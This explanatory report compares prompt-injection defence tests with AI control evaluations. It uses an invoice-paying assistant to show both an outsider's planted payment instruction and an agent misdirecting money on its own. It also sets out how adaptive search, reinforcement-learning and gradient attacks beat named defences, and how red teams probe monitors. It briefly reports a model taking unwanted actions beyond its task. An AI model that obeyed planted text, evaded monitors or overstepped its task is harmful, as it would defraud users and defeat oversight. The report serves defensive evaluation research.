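# Adaptive attackers in tests of prompt-injection defences and in AI control evaluations

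## Two ways of testing whether an AI agent can be made to do harm

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools, so that what it writes can send an email, change a file or move money. Two fields of research test the safeguards around such agents by attacking them. In research on prompt injection, the attacker is assumed to be an outsider who plants instructions in material the agent reads, to make it act against its user. In research on AI control, researchers assume that the agent itself may be trying to cause harm, and test whether the safeguards would still prevent it. Researchers in both fields usually publish how often their attacks worked. These figures are hard to compare because each field makes its own assumptions about who the attacker is, what the attacker knows and how many tries the attacker gets.

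### An assistant that pays invoices

The word "agent" has no settled definition. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of large AI developers, loosely defines an agent as a system that uses outside tools to pursue goals for a user. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, divide the system into a model, a harness, an environment and a person or institution that delegates authority. The harness is the software around the model that assembles its prompt, keeps its memory, handles its credentials and lists the tools it may use. The division matters for safety because a model needs tools to make a payment, however capable it is, and even a weak model can empty a firm's account if it has the banking credentials.

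The model can act on the bank only by writing a tool call, a short structured request that names an operation and its arguments (pay, this account, this amount). The harness passes the request to the bank's software, which can check who is asking and whether the request has the right form, record it and send back a result. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle around that call. The agent starts with instructions from its developer and a request from its user. It may look up documents and reason about a plan. Then it writes a tool call, the result is added to its memory as new text, and the cycle repeats with that text available to the agent.

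Suppose a firm gives such an assistant access to its inbox and bank account, and an employee asks it every Friday to pay the invoices that have come in. The assistant opens an email, reads an invoice from a paper supplier, finds the amount and account number, and writes the tool call that pays it.

One week an outsider sends an invoice that looks like the others but contains a hidden instruction telling the assistant to pay into the outsider's account. The email tool returns the whole text. If the model mistakes the hidden instruction for a real one, it writes a tool call with the outsider's account number, and the bank pays without anyone having stolen a password. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. In direct prompt injection, the Frontier Model Forum explains, the user types the malicious text into the system. Here the employee is honest and doesn't know about the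 instruction.

The attack works because a language model doesn't have separate channels for its various inputs, as an ordinary program does. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent holds everything in a single memory, which the model reads as one sequence, with markers separating the developer's instructions, the user's request and whatever the tools have returned. Nothing enforces these markers, so the model may follow text in an invoice that resembles an instruction.

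Paying invoices is also hard to protect. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two things an attacker may want: a call to a tool that the user never asked for, or a call to the right tool with the attacker's arguments. The invoice attack is the second kind. The employee did ask for a payment, so a payment alone is not a warning sign. The paper also sorts user requests by how much they leave open. A request may specify the action and every detail, name the action but leave the details to a document, or let the document determine the action too. Attacks succeeded far more often on requests of the last kind. "Pay this week's invoices" is the middle kind, because the assistant is meant to take account numbers from the invoices so that nobody has to type them. A defence that forbade the assistant to act on anything it read in an invoice would be safe, but it would also prevent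 the assistant from doing its job.

### The same payment without an outsider

The same harm can occur without an outsider. In this case every invoice is genuine, but the assistant writes a tool call with the wrong account number because it is trying to misdirect the money. The bank's log shows the same entry as before, but there is no planted text to find. The assistant, which was the victim of the attack in the first case, is now the attacker.

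To test for this, evaluators assume that the agent is hostile, much as a fire drill assumes a fire, but they don't have to believe that it is. There is some evidence that agents can do unwanted things without an attacker. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model built to work alone for long periods took unwanted actions during limited internal use, that existing evaluations had not caught the behaviour, and that the company paused access while it built better safeguards. By OpenAI's account, the model was pursuing the tasks people had set it, so the episode is evidence of overreach and has little bearing on hostile intent. A test that assumes the worst intent should also cover most overreach, but perhaps not all, since an honest mistake can take a form that no sensible attacker would choose.

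Industry guidance tends to put the two versions of the invoice story under one heading. The Frontier Model Forum names the risk of "misaligned agent actions" as a chief security challenge, meaning consequential actions outside the scope that the deployer intended. The causes it lists are prompt injections and other adversarial inputs, misaligned instructions, and errors that compound over a long task. This grouping makes sense for a firm that has lost the money, and for many safeguards. In one of the Forum's examples, a stranger's message directs an email agent to collect sensitive mail and forward it. One remedy the Forum suggests is to let the agent write only to approved recipients, which would work just as well if the agent had decided on its own to forward the mail.

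The grouping is limited, however, because an assistant that deliberately misdirects payments barely falls within the Forum's scope. Where no attacker is present, the Forum speaks of accidental harm, in which the agent tries to carry out a benign request but does it in a way the user did not intend. The Forum comes closest to describing a hostile agent when it says that agents inside an organisation can pose insider threats, but its definition of an insider threat covers both intentional and unintentional damage.

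In January 2026 the US standards agency, NIST, asked for comments on agent security in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). According to a news summary, Quantum Zeitgeist's *NIST CAISI Issues Request for Information on Securing AI Agent Systems*, the request covers both indirect prompt injection and models that do harm without any malicious input, for instance because their goals are misaligned. Research agendas separate the two topics more. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (lead writers Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which had more than 100 contributors, puts defences against prompt injection in its chapter on developing secure systems and gives control a chapter of its own. The split probably reflects who does the work, and it makes it easy for each group to miss what the other has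 learned about testing.

### What stands in the attacker's way

An injection defence is a measure meant to stop planted instructions from causing harmful actions. Wang and colleagues collected 41 papers, up to October 2025, that propose one, and most of them fit into four families. Prompting leaves the model unchanged and alters the text it receives, for example by clearly marking where the invoice begins and ends or by repeating the employee's request after it. Training adjusts the model to prioritise the developer's and user's instructions over anything in a document. Detectors are classifiers or additional language models that look for planted instructions and remove or flag them. Deterministic policy checks use ordinary code outside the model to permit or block each action by fixed rules, such as allowing payments only to accounts on the firm's list of suppliers.

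The first three families of defence make the assistant less likely to obey the planted line. A policy check does not need to recognise that line. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers not to rely on detection alone and to set some limits that no text the agent reads can override. Ma and colleagues identify a drawback, which is that such checks need a clear statement of what the agent is supposed to do. The supplier list, for example, will hold up the first invoice from every new supplier until a person adds the account.

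The four families perform very differently in the second version of the story. A detector finds no planted instructions because there are none, and training the model to distrust invoices doesn't help because the invoices are honest. The supplier list still blocks the payment. A monitor, which is a model or person that reviews an agent's inputs or actions and can flag or stop them, might block it too. OpenAI describes a monitor that follows an agent's whole course of action, since steps that look acceptable individually can add up to something nobody would approve. It can pause the session and alert the user.

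### How the tests work

A control evaluation tests whether the safeguards around an AI would prevent harm if the AI itself were trying to cause it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the standard form. A human red team controls every model in the scenario that the developer does not trust, and tries to bring about a harmful outcome despite the safeguards. In the invoice example, the red team would take the assistant's place, receive the employee's request and the real invoices, write the tool calls, and try to get one payment to the wrong account. The result becomes part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting.

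Both fields have a "red team", the people or models that play the attacker. In injection research, the red team writes the documents, such as invoices, that carry the planted instructions. Models increasingly do the red team's work. Ma and colleagues have a language model draft and revise the planted instructions, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes having pre-release models test the company's own containment so that engineers can find and patch its weaknesses.

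What the red team may do depends on the threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can control, and what resources it has. The outsider might want a payment, know that the firm uses some assistant, control nothing except the invoices, and be able to send at most a few dozen of them. The hostile assistant wants the same thing, but nearly everything else in the threat model changes because it has read the inbox and writes the tool calls itself. Developers also use threat models in their own risk documents. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on its model Claude Mythos Preview, sets out a threat model near the front, followed by specific pathways by which harm could come about.

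The usual result is an attack success rate, a phrase with two meanings. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the test environment on which much of the later injection research builds, uses it for the share of scenarios in which the attacker's goal is met. Each scenario pairs one honest task with one attacker's goal. The banking part has 16 tasks, such as paying a bill from a file, and 9 goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account, which makes 144 of the 629 scenarios. Ordinary code then checks the simulated bank to see where the money went. *AgentDojo* does not use a language model as judge because a successful injection might hijack the judge as well.

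Other tests count attempts instead of scenarios, which can give a very different success rate. If an outsider sends ten doctored invoices to each of twenty firms and every firm pays one, the attack has succeeded in 10% of attempts but 100% of scenarios, and the firms would care about the scenario rate.

### Fixed attacks and attackers who respond

This report compares the two fields because events happened in a different order in each. Many injection defences were published with static tests, in which the attacks were fixed before the defence was known. Ma and colleagues find that the evidence for most published defences comes from the hand-written attacks supplied with benchmarks such as AgentDojo. Yet Debenedetti and colleagues had warned that it is very easy to build a weak defence that stops one particular attack, and had designed AgentDojo to accept new attacks aimed at new defences.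 Some researchers did use it that way, but the ready-made attacks were available, cost little to run, and made results easier to compare across papers.

Wang and colleagues found that 14 of the 37 attack papers they reviewed use automated search to find effective wording, while defences and benchmarks still rely mainly on manual templates. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports the same reliance on static testing for safeguards outside the model, although its survey credits several designers with having attacked their own work. Static testing has continued since. *RAISED* (2026), a training defence from October, claims robustness only to static attacks. The paper also reports a test with an adaptive attacker, one who chooses or revises attacks in response to the defence being tested, but for most combinations of model and defence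 the automated attack never achieved a first success from which to improve. The paper does not count that failure as evidence for the defence. Many other defences were presented less candidly, and several that had seemed robust failed once an attacker could adapt to them.

In a control evaluation, the red team by design studies the safeguards and looks for a way to cause harm despite them. A test that used a list of misdirected payments written before the monitor was built would hardly count as a control evaluation. Even a test with an adaptive red team can be incomplete. Anthropic corrected its risk update three days after the date on its cover to make clear that the red team had attacked one key component of the monitoring system, because a reader might have assumed it had attacked the whole system.

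Researchers in both fields say they test the worst case, but they vary different things. Injection researchers treat the assistant as a victim whose model and software they trust, and test it with the worst possible invoice, which in the strictest tests is written by someone who knows the defence in full. Control researchers test the worst possible assistant, and the invoices can be ordinary. A firm with an excellent record against planted instructions has therefore learned almost nothing about an assistant that misdirects money unprompted. Control tests are somewhat more informative about injection, because a supplier list or a monitor that stops a hostile assistant's payment may stop the same payment when an outsider is behind it. Even that inference could fail if the monitor also reads the invoices and nobody planted instructions in them during the test.

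## What makes an attacker adaptive

Researchers have used "adaptive" to describe at least four ways of attacking a defence, and a weak defence can survive some of them.

Suppose the firm with the invoice-paying assistant installs a detector to screen its invoices. Someone who wants to test it could:

- reuse planted instructions that beat an earlier detector;
- run a generic optimiser, a program that keeps rewriting an instruction and retains whatever scores best, on its default settings;
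- read how this detector works, guess what it will miss, and write an instruction to fit;
- send an invoice, see what the detector does with it, and change the next invoice accordingly.

Reusing old attacks doesn't count as adaptive, even if the attacks were adaptive when they were new. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) found in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that researchers often took an "adaptive" attack that had beaten an earlier defence and ran it on their own defence without considering how the attack should change. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) explain in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that people have tuned existing attacks and their settings only against existing defences, so there is a good chance the attacks will work badly against a new one.

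The generic optimiser is harder to classify. It responds to the defence in a narrow sense, since each new wording depends on the last one's score. But nobody has checked whether the score is a useful guide against this detector. If the detector blocks everything the optimiser tries at first, the optimiser has nothing to improve on, which is roughly what happened to the automated attack on the RAISED defence. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, do not count such runs as adaptive when the tester has neither fitted the optimiser to the defence nor given it much computing power. Their own attacks also use general techniques such as random search and reinforcement learning, but they tuned these techniques, scaled them up and chose the one they thought most likely to work against each defence. So the same algorithm can be adaptive in one test and not in another,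 depending on whether someone fitted it to the target.

An attacker who designs an attack against the particular defence being tested is clearly adaptive. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of the defence and restricted only by the threat model. An attacker who revises an attack based on the defence's responses is adaptive too, and in practice the two go together. Tramèr and colleagues read each defence's paper and source code, wrote down hypotheses about why it might fail, built an attack, and used what they learned to build the next one. An outsider who knows nothing about the detector but watches which invoices get paid is also adaptive, though less well informed.

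The kind of attacker matters only when a developer reports that nothing got through. If an attack works, the defence can fail, wherever the attack came from. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten ways of detecting manipulated images and found six of them much less effective than believed, even against attacks that took no account of the detector.

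### The order of moves

Let S(d, a) be the attack success rate when the attacker uses attack a against defence d, measured here as the share of scenarios in which the money goes to the wrong account. The defender picks d first. The attacker then picks the a that makes S(d, a) as large as possible. A defender who expects this should choose the d for which that largest value is smallest:

$$\min_{d}\ \max_{a \in A}\ S(d,a)$$

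Here A is the set of all attacks that the threat model allows. A static test replaces A with a list T that someone wrote beforehand. Every attack in T is also in A, so an attacker who is free to use all of A can do at least as well as the best attack on the list:

$$\max_{a \in T} S(d,a)\ \le\ \max_{a \in A} S(d,a)$$

The two sides are equal only if the list happens to contain an attack as good as the best one. A static test can therefore understate the worst case but cannot overstate it, and the result gives no hint of the size of the gap. (This holds for the true rates. A rate measured over a few trials can come out too high by luck.)

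The inequality also applies to an adaptive test, which still covers only part of A. Carlini and colleagues point out that the true maximum usually takes far too much computation to find, so testers have to approximate it. An adaptive tester should get a better approximation by choosing attacks after seeing d. Random testing is no substitute for this. In an example from Carlini and colleagues, a system fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, whereas someone deliberately looking for it may find it quickly.

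A static test can also reverse the order of play. If the developer of the detector has the list T on the desk while building it, the developer moves last and only has to beat the list. Tramèr and colleagues turn this into an informal theorem: for any proposed attack, someone can build a non-robust defence that prevents it. A detector that blocks the exact wording of one published injection would do. In symbols, if some d brings S(d, a) to nearly zero for every single a, then

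$$\max_{a}\ \min_{d}\ S(d,a)\ \approx\ 0$$

and this is compatible with every available defence failing almost completely once the attacker moves second.

The choice of defence can go wrong, as in a hypothetical case where two attacks are already public and nobody has yet thought of a third.

| | Published attack 1 | Published attack 2 | New attack | Worst published attack | Worst of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
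| Defence A | 0% | 5% | 90% | 5% | 90% |
| Defence B | 20% | 25% | 30% | 25% | 30% |

Defence A does better in a static test with the two published attacks. Their worst-case success rate is 5% against A, compared with 25% against B, and their average is 2.5%, compared with 22.5%. But an attacker who moves second will use the new attack, which succeeds 90% of the time against A and 30% of the time against B, so by the min-max rule the firm should buy B.

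Buying A is still defensible if the only people who attack the firm copy their invoices from the internet, because then the published attacks are the ones that matter. But the firm would need evidence that its attackers are limited to such people, and the static test doesn't provide any.

### Older versions of the same idea

Security researchers let the attacker move second long before language models existed. Nasr and colleagues recount that formal definitions in cryptography cover all attackers within some assumed limit on computing power, such as all those that run in polynomial time. Such a definition doesn't list particular attacks, so a designer cannot meet it just by blocking the attacks on a list. It has the same form as the maximum over A above, with A limited by the attacker's resources.

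Computer scientists also distinguish between oblivious and adaptive adversaries when they study online algorithms, which must answer requests one at a time without knowing what comes next, as a computer does when it decides which data to keep in fast memory. To measure how badly such an algorithm can do, they imagine an adversary who writes the requests. An oblivious adversary knows the algorithm but must write the whole sequence in advance, while an adaptive adversary sees each answer before choosing the next request. The difference matters only if the algorithm makes random choices, because an oblivious adversary can work out all of a deterministic algorithm's answers beforehand. Ben-David, Borodin and colleagues proved in *On the power of randomization in on-line algorithms* that the power of randomisation is "severely limited" against an adaptive adversary.

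In these terms, an outsider who studies the firm's detector and then sends forty doctored invoices in one morning is oblivious, even though they wrote every invoice with this detector in mind. An outsider who sends one, waits to see whether the money arrives, and then rewords the next is adaptive. The second outsider learns a good deal by waiting, because nobody can calculate exactly how a language model will react to each invoice. Both are adaptive in the sense used for defence testing, because both chose their attacks in response to the defence.

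The word "oblivious" can mislead here, because Tramèr and colleagues use it for an attacker who does not know the defence exists. That attacker is much weaker than the theorists' oblivious adversary, who has read the code. A developer who reports success against the weaker attacker has shown very little, and Tramèr and colleagues suggest moving such results to an appendix.

### How defences for image classifiers failed

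Machine learning researchers learned most of this from image classifiers, networks that assign a label such as "truck" to a picture. An adversarial example is a picture altered so slightly that it looks unchanged, yet the network mislabels it. The usual way to make one is to take many small steps along the gradient, a calculation of how each pixel should change to increase the network's error. From about 2014, researchers published many defences, and others kept breaking them.

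Carlini and Wagner tested ten methods for detecting manipulated images, and all ten failed once the attack took the detector into account. One detector, tested on handwritten digits, caught 98.5% of manipulated images when the attacker did not know about it. Attacks designed to evade it succeeded every time and needed changes to the images only about 10% larger than before.

A year later Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, whose developers all claimed they could withstand an attacker with full access. Seven of them relied on what the researchers named obfuscated gradients. These defences made the gradient useless, for instance by adding a step that has no gradient or by making random changes to the picture. The standard attack failed because it relies on the gradient, although the harmful pictures still existed. Athalye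 and colleagues designed attacks to get around this and defeated six of the seven defences completely and one partially. The developers of one randomised defence had dismissed a stronger attack as computationally "impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged over the random changes at each step and reduced the classifier's accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

The same study contains a real example of the pattern in the table above. One defence combined an unusual encoding of the pixels with adversarial training, in which the developer trains the network on adversarial examples. It kept 80% accuracy under its developers' own attack. Athalye and colleagues reproduced that figure, then reduced accuracy to 30% with an attack suited to the encoding. Adversarial training alone kept 47% accuracy against attacks of the same strength, so the encoding had looked like a large improvement but actually made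 the network easier to attack.

Plain adversarial training was one of the two defences that the study could not break, and it closely resembles the min-max formula. At each training step, the developer acts as an attacker who moves second, searching for the most damaging change to each picture given the current network. The developer then adjusts the network to resist those changes.

Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of defences tested against adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then attacked thirteen recent defences, almost all of which had been tested this way, and got past every one. The sample was not random, since they chose defences that illustrated different ideas, but they did not select them by result. The teams behind twelve of the thirteen replied and confirmed the findings.

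The reasons for these later failures are more instructive than their number, because the developers already knew what an adaptive attack was and had tried to carry one out. One team had built a classifier guarded by a separate detector for each label. An attacker has to fool only the detector for the label the classifier outputs, but the team's attack tried to fool the detectors for all the wrong labels at once and wasted most of its effort. Tramèr and colleagues had at first expected this defence to survive, but they corrected the attack's objective and cut the defence's accuracy from 30% to 11%. Another team mixed each picture with others before classifying it, and reported accuracy of 63.4% against attackers unaware of the mixing and roughly 57% against adaptive ones. An attack that included the mixing step reduced accuracy to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% of the same network without mixing.

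The cycle continues for images. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) says adversarial training is still robust in practice. But it also says the method is expensive for large models, protects poorly against other kinds of attack, and reduces accuracy on ordinary images. When researchers turned to language models, many went back to testing defences against fixed lists of attacks. Nasr and colleagues got past twelve defences that had been tested this way or with similarly weak methods.

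### Defenders who patch

Giving the attacker the last move may seem unfair to defenders, because in practice neither side moves last. If an outsider finds a wording that gets past the detector, the firm can update the detector the following week, and the outsider will then look for another wording.

However, a test concerns one fixed version of a defence. The patched detector is a new defence d′ with its own worst case, so the old result doesn't apply to it. Athalye and colleagues say that after a modification, an adaptive attack is one that uses knowledge of the new defence. They compare the final adaptive attack to the held-out data on which developers check a finished model. If a developer patches the weaknesses that the red team found and then reports that the red team's attacks no longer work, the developer has checked only that the patch works against those attacks. Attackers can study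 a version while it is in use, so for that version they do move last.

Some defences change as they run. This doesn't let the defender move after the attacker, because the developer fixes the procedure for adjusting in advance and an attacker can plan for it. That procedure is the d in the formula. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) tested nine such defences for image classifiers. The defences either clean up each incoming picture or readjust the network for it. All nine were less robust than reported. The smallest drop was about five percentage points and the largest was from 65% accuracy to 12.6%. Four of the defences made the underlying network weaker than it was without them. The same reasoning should apply to a detector that retrains every night on the previous day's invoices, so the red team should attack the retraining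 rule as well as the current detector.

The objection is partly right. A firm that patches within an hour loses less money than one that takes a month, and a test of a fixed version doesn't measure that difference. A firm that updates its detector weekly also can't hire a human red team every week. A reasonable compromise might be to rerun the old attacks after every small change, as a cheap check that nothing has become worse, and to commission a new adaptive test after any change that could matter. Tramèr and colleagues accept the use of old attacks as a sanity check.

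### What control evaluations can take from this

Control evaluations already have the right order of moves, since the red team attacks safeguards that are in place. The field is younger than image research and can learn from how such tests went wrong there. More than thirty defences built by image researchers looked better in their developers' tests than they were, even though in many of the later cases the attack was also designed after the defence.

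Some of these checks would carry over to control evaluations with little change. Carlini and colleagues advise testers to confirm that an attack works on a similar system without the defence. In the invoice case, the red team should first try to misdirect a payment with the monitor switched off. If it often fails even then, its failure against the monitor is weak evidence that the monitor works. Testers can also compare adaptive attacks with attacks that ignore the defence. Against one version of the defence that mixed pictures, the adaptive attack did hardly better than an attack of that kind, which Tramèr and colleagues took as a red flag. A control red team that has studied the monitor should likewise beat one that has not. If it doesn't, it most likely made poor use of what it knew, although a rigid safeguard, such as a list of approved suppliers, may have little in its design to exploit.

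Evaluators should choose the attacker's objective with the same care. If a red team only has to cause one wrong payment, its instructions should not demand more, or it will repeat the mistake of the team that tried to fool all its detectors at once. Carlini and colleagues also want the attacker to have access to the whole defence. The difference between one component and the whole defence was central to Anthropic's correction to its risk update.

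A control team can follow the example only so far, because human red-teamers may manage a few dozen attempts, while a researcher can use a program to attack thousands of pictures. With so few attempts, noise could easily hide a difference between informed and uninformed red teams. The trial with the safeguards switched off needs far fewer attempts, because a competent red team should succeed nearly every time and even a handful of failures would be a warning.

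## How defences tested on fixed attacks fared against adaptive ones

In two studies from 2025, researchers took prompt-injection defences that had mostly looked strong against fixed attacks, designed attacks to defeat each one, and got past all of them. Earlier researchers had done the same with defences for image classifiers. Researchers who ran similar tests in 2026 found smaller and less consistent gaps between results against fixed and adaptive attacks, and a different kind of defence held up in one small test.

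### Eight defences on two small models

In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) implemented eight defences and chose an attack to suit each. Three were detectors: a small classifier trained to spot injections, a language model asked whether a text contained one, and a perplexity filter, which blocks text to which a language model assigns too low a probability. Four changed what the agent read by warning it, marking off the tool's output, repeating the user's request or paraphrasing the outside text. The eighth was to train the agent on examples of attacks it had resisted.

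The test used 100 random cases from InjecAgent, a benchmark of planted instructions for an agent to do direct harm, such as making a payment, or to steal data. The agents ran on two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B. The attacker had full access to the model, the defence and the prompts, and used gradients to build a string that was placed beside the planted instruction to make the agent more likely to call the tool the attacker wanted. When the defence was a detector, the string also had to make it classify the text as harmless.

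Plain planted instructions succeeded in 56% of cases against the undefended Vicuna agent and 9% against the undefended Llama agent. Most defences lowered the Vicuna figure, and training on examples of resisted attacks reduced it to 12%. The adaptive attacks succeeded in more than half of cases against every defence on both agents.

A jump from 9% to over 50% exaggerates the effect of adapting, though, because an optimised string is a stronger attack than a plain instruction even if it wasn't designed to beat the defence. Zhan and colleagues separated the two effects for the perplexity filter and the paraphraser by optimising some strings against an undefended agent and others against the defended one, then trying both on the defended agent. On Vicuna, strings optimised without the defence got past the perplexity filter in 24% of cases, and strings optimised against it did so in 76%. For paraphrasing,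 the figures were 53% and 79%. On Llama, they were 22% and 61% for the filter, and 8% and 54% for paraphrasing. Optimising against the defence therefore raised the success rate by between 26 and 52 percentage points by itself.

The study's results may not fully apply to real systems. It tested each defence alone, and a firm that ran all three detectors together might have done better. The attack also steered only the agent's first step, while data theft needed a second. On Vicuna, it succeeded on average in 90% of direct-harm cases but 68% of data thefts. The attack also used gradients, which an outsider who sends invoices to a firm can seldom compute through the firm's model.

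### Twelve defences and one loop

The attacks that Nasr and colleagues published seven months later mostly did without gradients. They picked twelve recent, well-known defences to cover a wide range of techniques:

- Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO change the prompt;
- Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model;
- Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are detectors;
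- Data Sentinel and MELON rely on something that the attacker is assumed not to know.

RPO and Circuit Breakers address jailbreaks, in which the user, rather than an outsider, tries to make a model do what its developer forbids. The other ten defences address prompt injection.

The researchers chose the twelve defences for variety, so we cannot infer from all twelve failing what share of all defences would fail. They also left out defences that fix the agent's plan before it reads any outside text. In most of their scenarios, an attack on such a defence was bound to fail because the planted text arrives too late to change the plan. They add that these defences suit only some tasks, and that a fair test would need scenarios where the plan has to depend on what the agent reads. The result is therefore about defences that depend on a model's judgement, either the agent's own or a detector's.

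All the attacks repeat the same four steps. Suppose the attacker wants the invoice assistant to pay the wrong account. They propose one or more wordings of the planted instruction, score each by what the assistant does with it, select the most promising, and update their method before proposing again. The four families of attack carry out these steps differently.

Gradient methods use the model's internals to work out which word fragments to change. The team found them unreliable on language models and used them only against RPO. In the reinforcement-learning attack, a language model proposes a text, sees the response and a score, and tries again, five times per session. The researchers ran 32 sessions for each sample, then adjusted the attacking model's weights to favour whatever had scored well. In the search attack, one language model rewrites earlier attempts, a second scores the results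 from 1 to 10, and a program keeps a varied pool of the best for the next round. This attack uses up to 800 queries per scenario and leaves the weights unchanged. The fourth family relies on human attackers. More than 500 people took part in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes, and together they beat every challenge.

The team tested each defence on the kind of benchmark its developers had used. For eight defences, they used 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, covering office work, messaging and travel. They left out its banking scenarios, which they considered less realistic, so the tests don't include the closest match to the invoice assistant.

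Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had let through as little as 1% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but the search attack succeeded against both in over 95% of scenarios. Among the trained defences, MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2% attack success rate, but the search attack reached 96%. The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded every time against StruQ and Circuit Breakers and 98% of the time against RPO. With Gemini-2.5 Pro as the agent's model, three of the four detectors failed in over 90% of scenarios, and the fourth, PIGuard, failed in 71%. The two defences that rely on a secret also failed.

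Nasr and colleagues warn that these figures are not necessarily comparable across defences, because the benchmarks and attacks differed. They wanted to show that the usual evaluations mislead, and ranking the defences would have required a different study. Their appendix contains a more even comparison, which uses the same search attack and the same AgentDojo scenarios on several models. The table shows results for two of those models. The attack figures are shares of scenarios, and the last column is the share of honest tasks that the agent completed.

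| Defence | Gemini-2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini-2.5 Pro, search attack | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search attack | Honest tasks done, Gemini-2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
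| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |

The 1% attack success rate for Spotlighting is not in the table. It comes from a run that applied Spotlighting to MetaSecAlign's model, which its developers had already trained to resist injections. On Gemini, the fixed attack succeeded 28% of the time with Spotlighting and 30% without it, so Spotlighting made almost no difference there even in a static test. The contrast between 1% and 95% is real, since the search attack reached 99% on MetaSecAlign's model, but the 1% was mostly due to the model rather than Spotlighting.

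The results on GPT-5 Mini show a worse problem with fixed attacks. The fixed attack in this comparison never succeeded against that model, with or without a defence, so a developer who tested on it could have reported a 0% attack success rate for any product. The search attack succeeded in 75% of scenarios on the undefended model and in about half with Spotlighting or PIGuard. This appears to conflict with the paper's remark that defences based on prompting offer no improvement over an undefended model. But the search's results vary a lot from run to run, and the researchers believe that a larger budget would have beaten GPT-5 Mini too.

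PIGuard's 71% is the best result in the Gemini columns, but the last column suggests that it achieved this by flagging many harmless inputs along with the attacks. The agent completed 39% of its honest tasks with PIGuard in place, against 74% without it. It is unclear whether PIGuard would keep any advantage if it were set to disrupt few enough honest tasks for a firm to accept.

### Smaller gaps in 2026

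He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, repeated the comparison on AgentDojo, this time with banking included. They tested seven of the same defences and recorded, for each one, the highest success rate among the fixed attacks and among six kinds of adaptive attack. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, these highest rates averaged 21.7% of scenarios for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, the adaptive average was 11.5 points higher than the fixed one. Both increases are much smaller than those Nasr and colleagues reported, which took success rates to 90% or more.

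The two averages come from different sets of scenarios. He and colleagues ran the fixed attacks on 420 scenarios but had the resources to run the adaptive ones on only 40, which they picked because they were vulnerable. That selection should inflate the adaptive average, so the true gap may be even smaller.

Other features of the study have the opposite effect. Its fixed-attack figure started higher because it is the best of several attacks, while the table above uses a single template. The study's search attack was only weakly adaptive because it ran on the default settings from Nasr and colleagues' evaluation. It succeeded in 57.5% of cases on Qwen3-4B with no defence, whereas the original search reached 100% on two undefended models, so its failures against a defence are weak evidence that the defence works.

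The study introduces a new defence, RETA, which trains an agent to check each action against the user's request. Its developers report that each of their six adaptive attacks succeeded in fewer than 10% of cases. This is better evidence than a static test would give, but the same attacks had little success in this setting anyway. The developers also ran the attacks themselves, so RETA still needs to be attacked by someone else.

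*PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) found both small and large gaps between fixed and adaptive attacks. The platform runs many defences through the same tests, which are mostly text tasks such as answering questions and summarising. The attacker wants the model's answer to contain something harmful, such as a phishing link, and doesn't need the model to call a tool. The adaptive attack starts from ten ways of disguising an instruction, then makes the text subtler if the defence caught it or more insistent if the model ignored it. With no defence, it succeeded in 99% of samples on average over 13 datasets, again on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. So a small model does not by itself explain the weak attacks in He and colleagues' study. It is probably easier to make a model write harmful text than to make it produce a working tool call.

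Against PISanitizer, which tries to remove planted instructions, the stronger of two fixed attacks succeeded in 11% of samples and the adaptive attack in 86%. Against PromptGuard, the rates were 30% and 92%. The adaptive attack was less successful against SecAlign++, a trained defence, where the rate rose from 7% to 21%, and against a detector called Attention Tracker, where it stayed at 1%. Both defences lowered the average score on tasks with no attack, from 74% for the undefended model to 58% with SecAlign++ and 15% with Attention Tracker, which blocked nearly everything on many of the datasets. SecAlign++ is the more interesting of the two because it kept much of its protection with only a moderate loss of performance on these tasks.

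Geng and colleagues also tested an attack with no instruction in it. They planted false information in documents the model was using to answer a question. The model gave the false answer in 81% of samples both with no defence and with PIGuard, and in 58% with SecAlign++. An outsider could do the same to the invoice assistant by printing their own account number where the supplier's should be, though the firm's supplier list would still stop that payment.

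### A policy check that held

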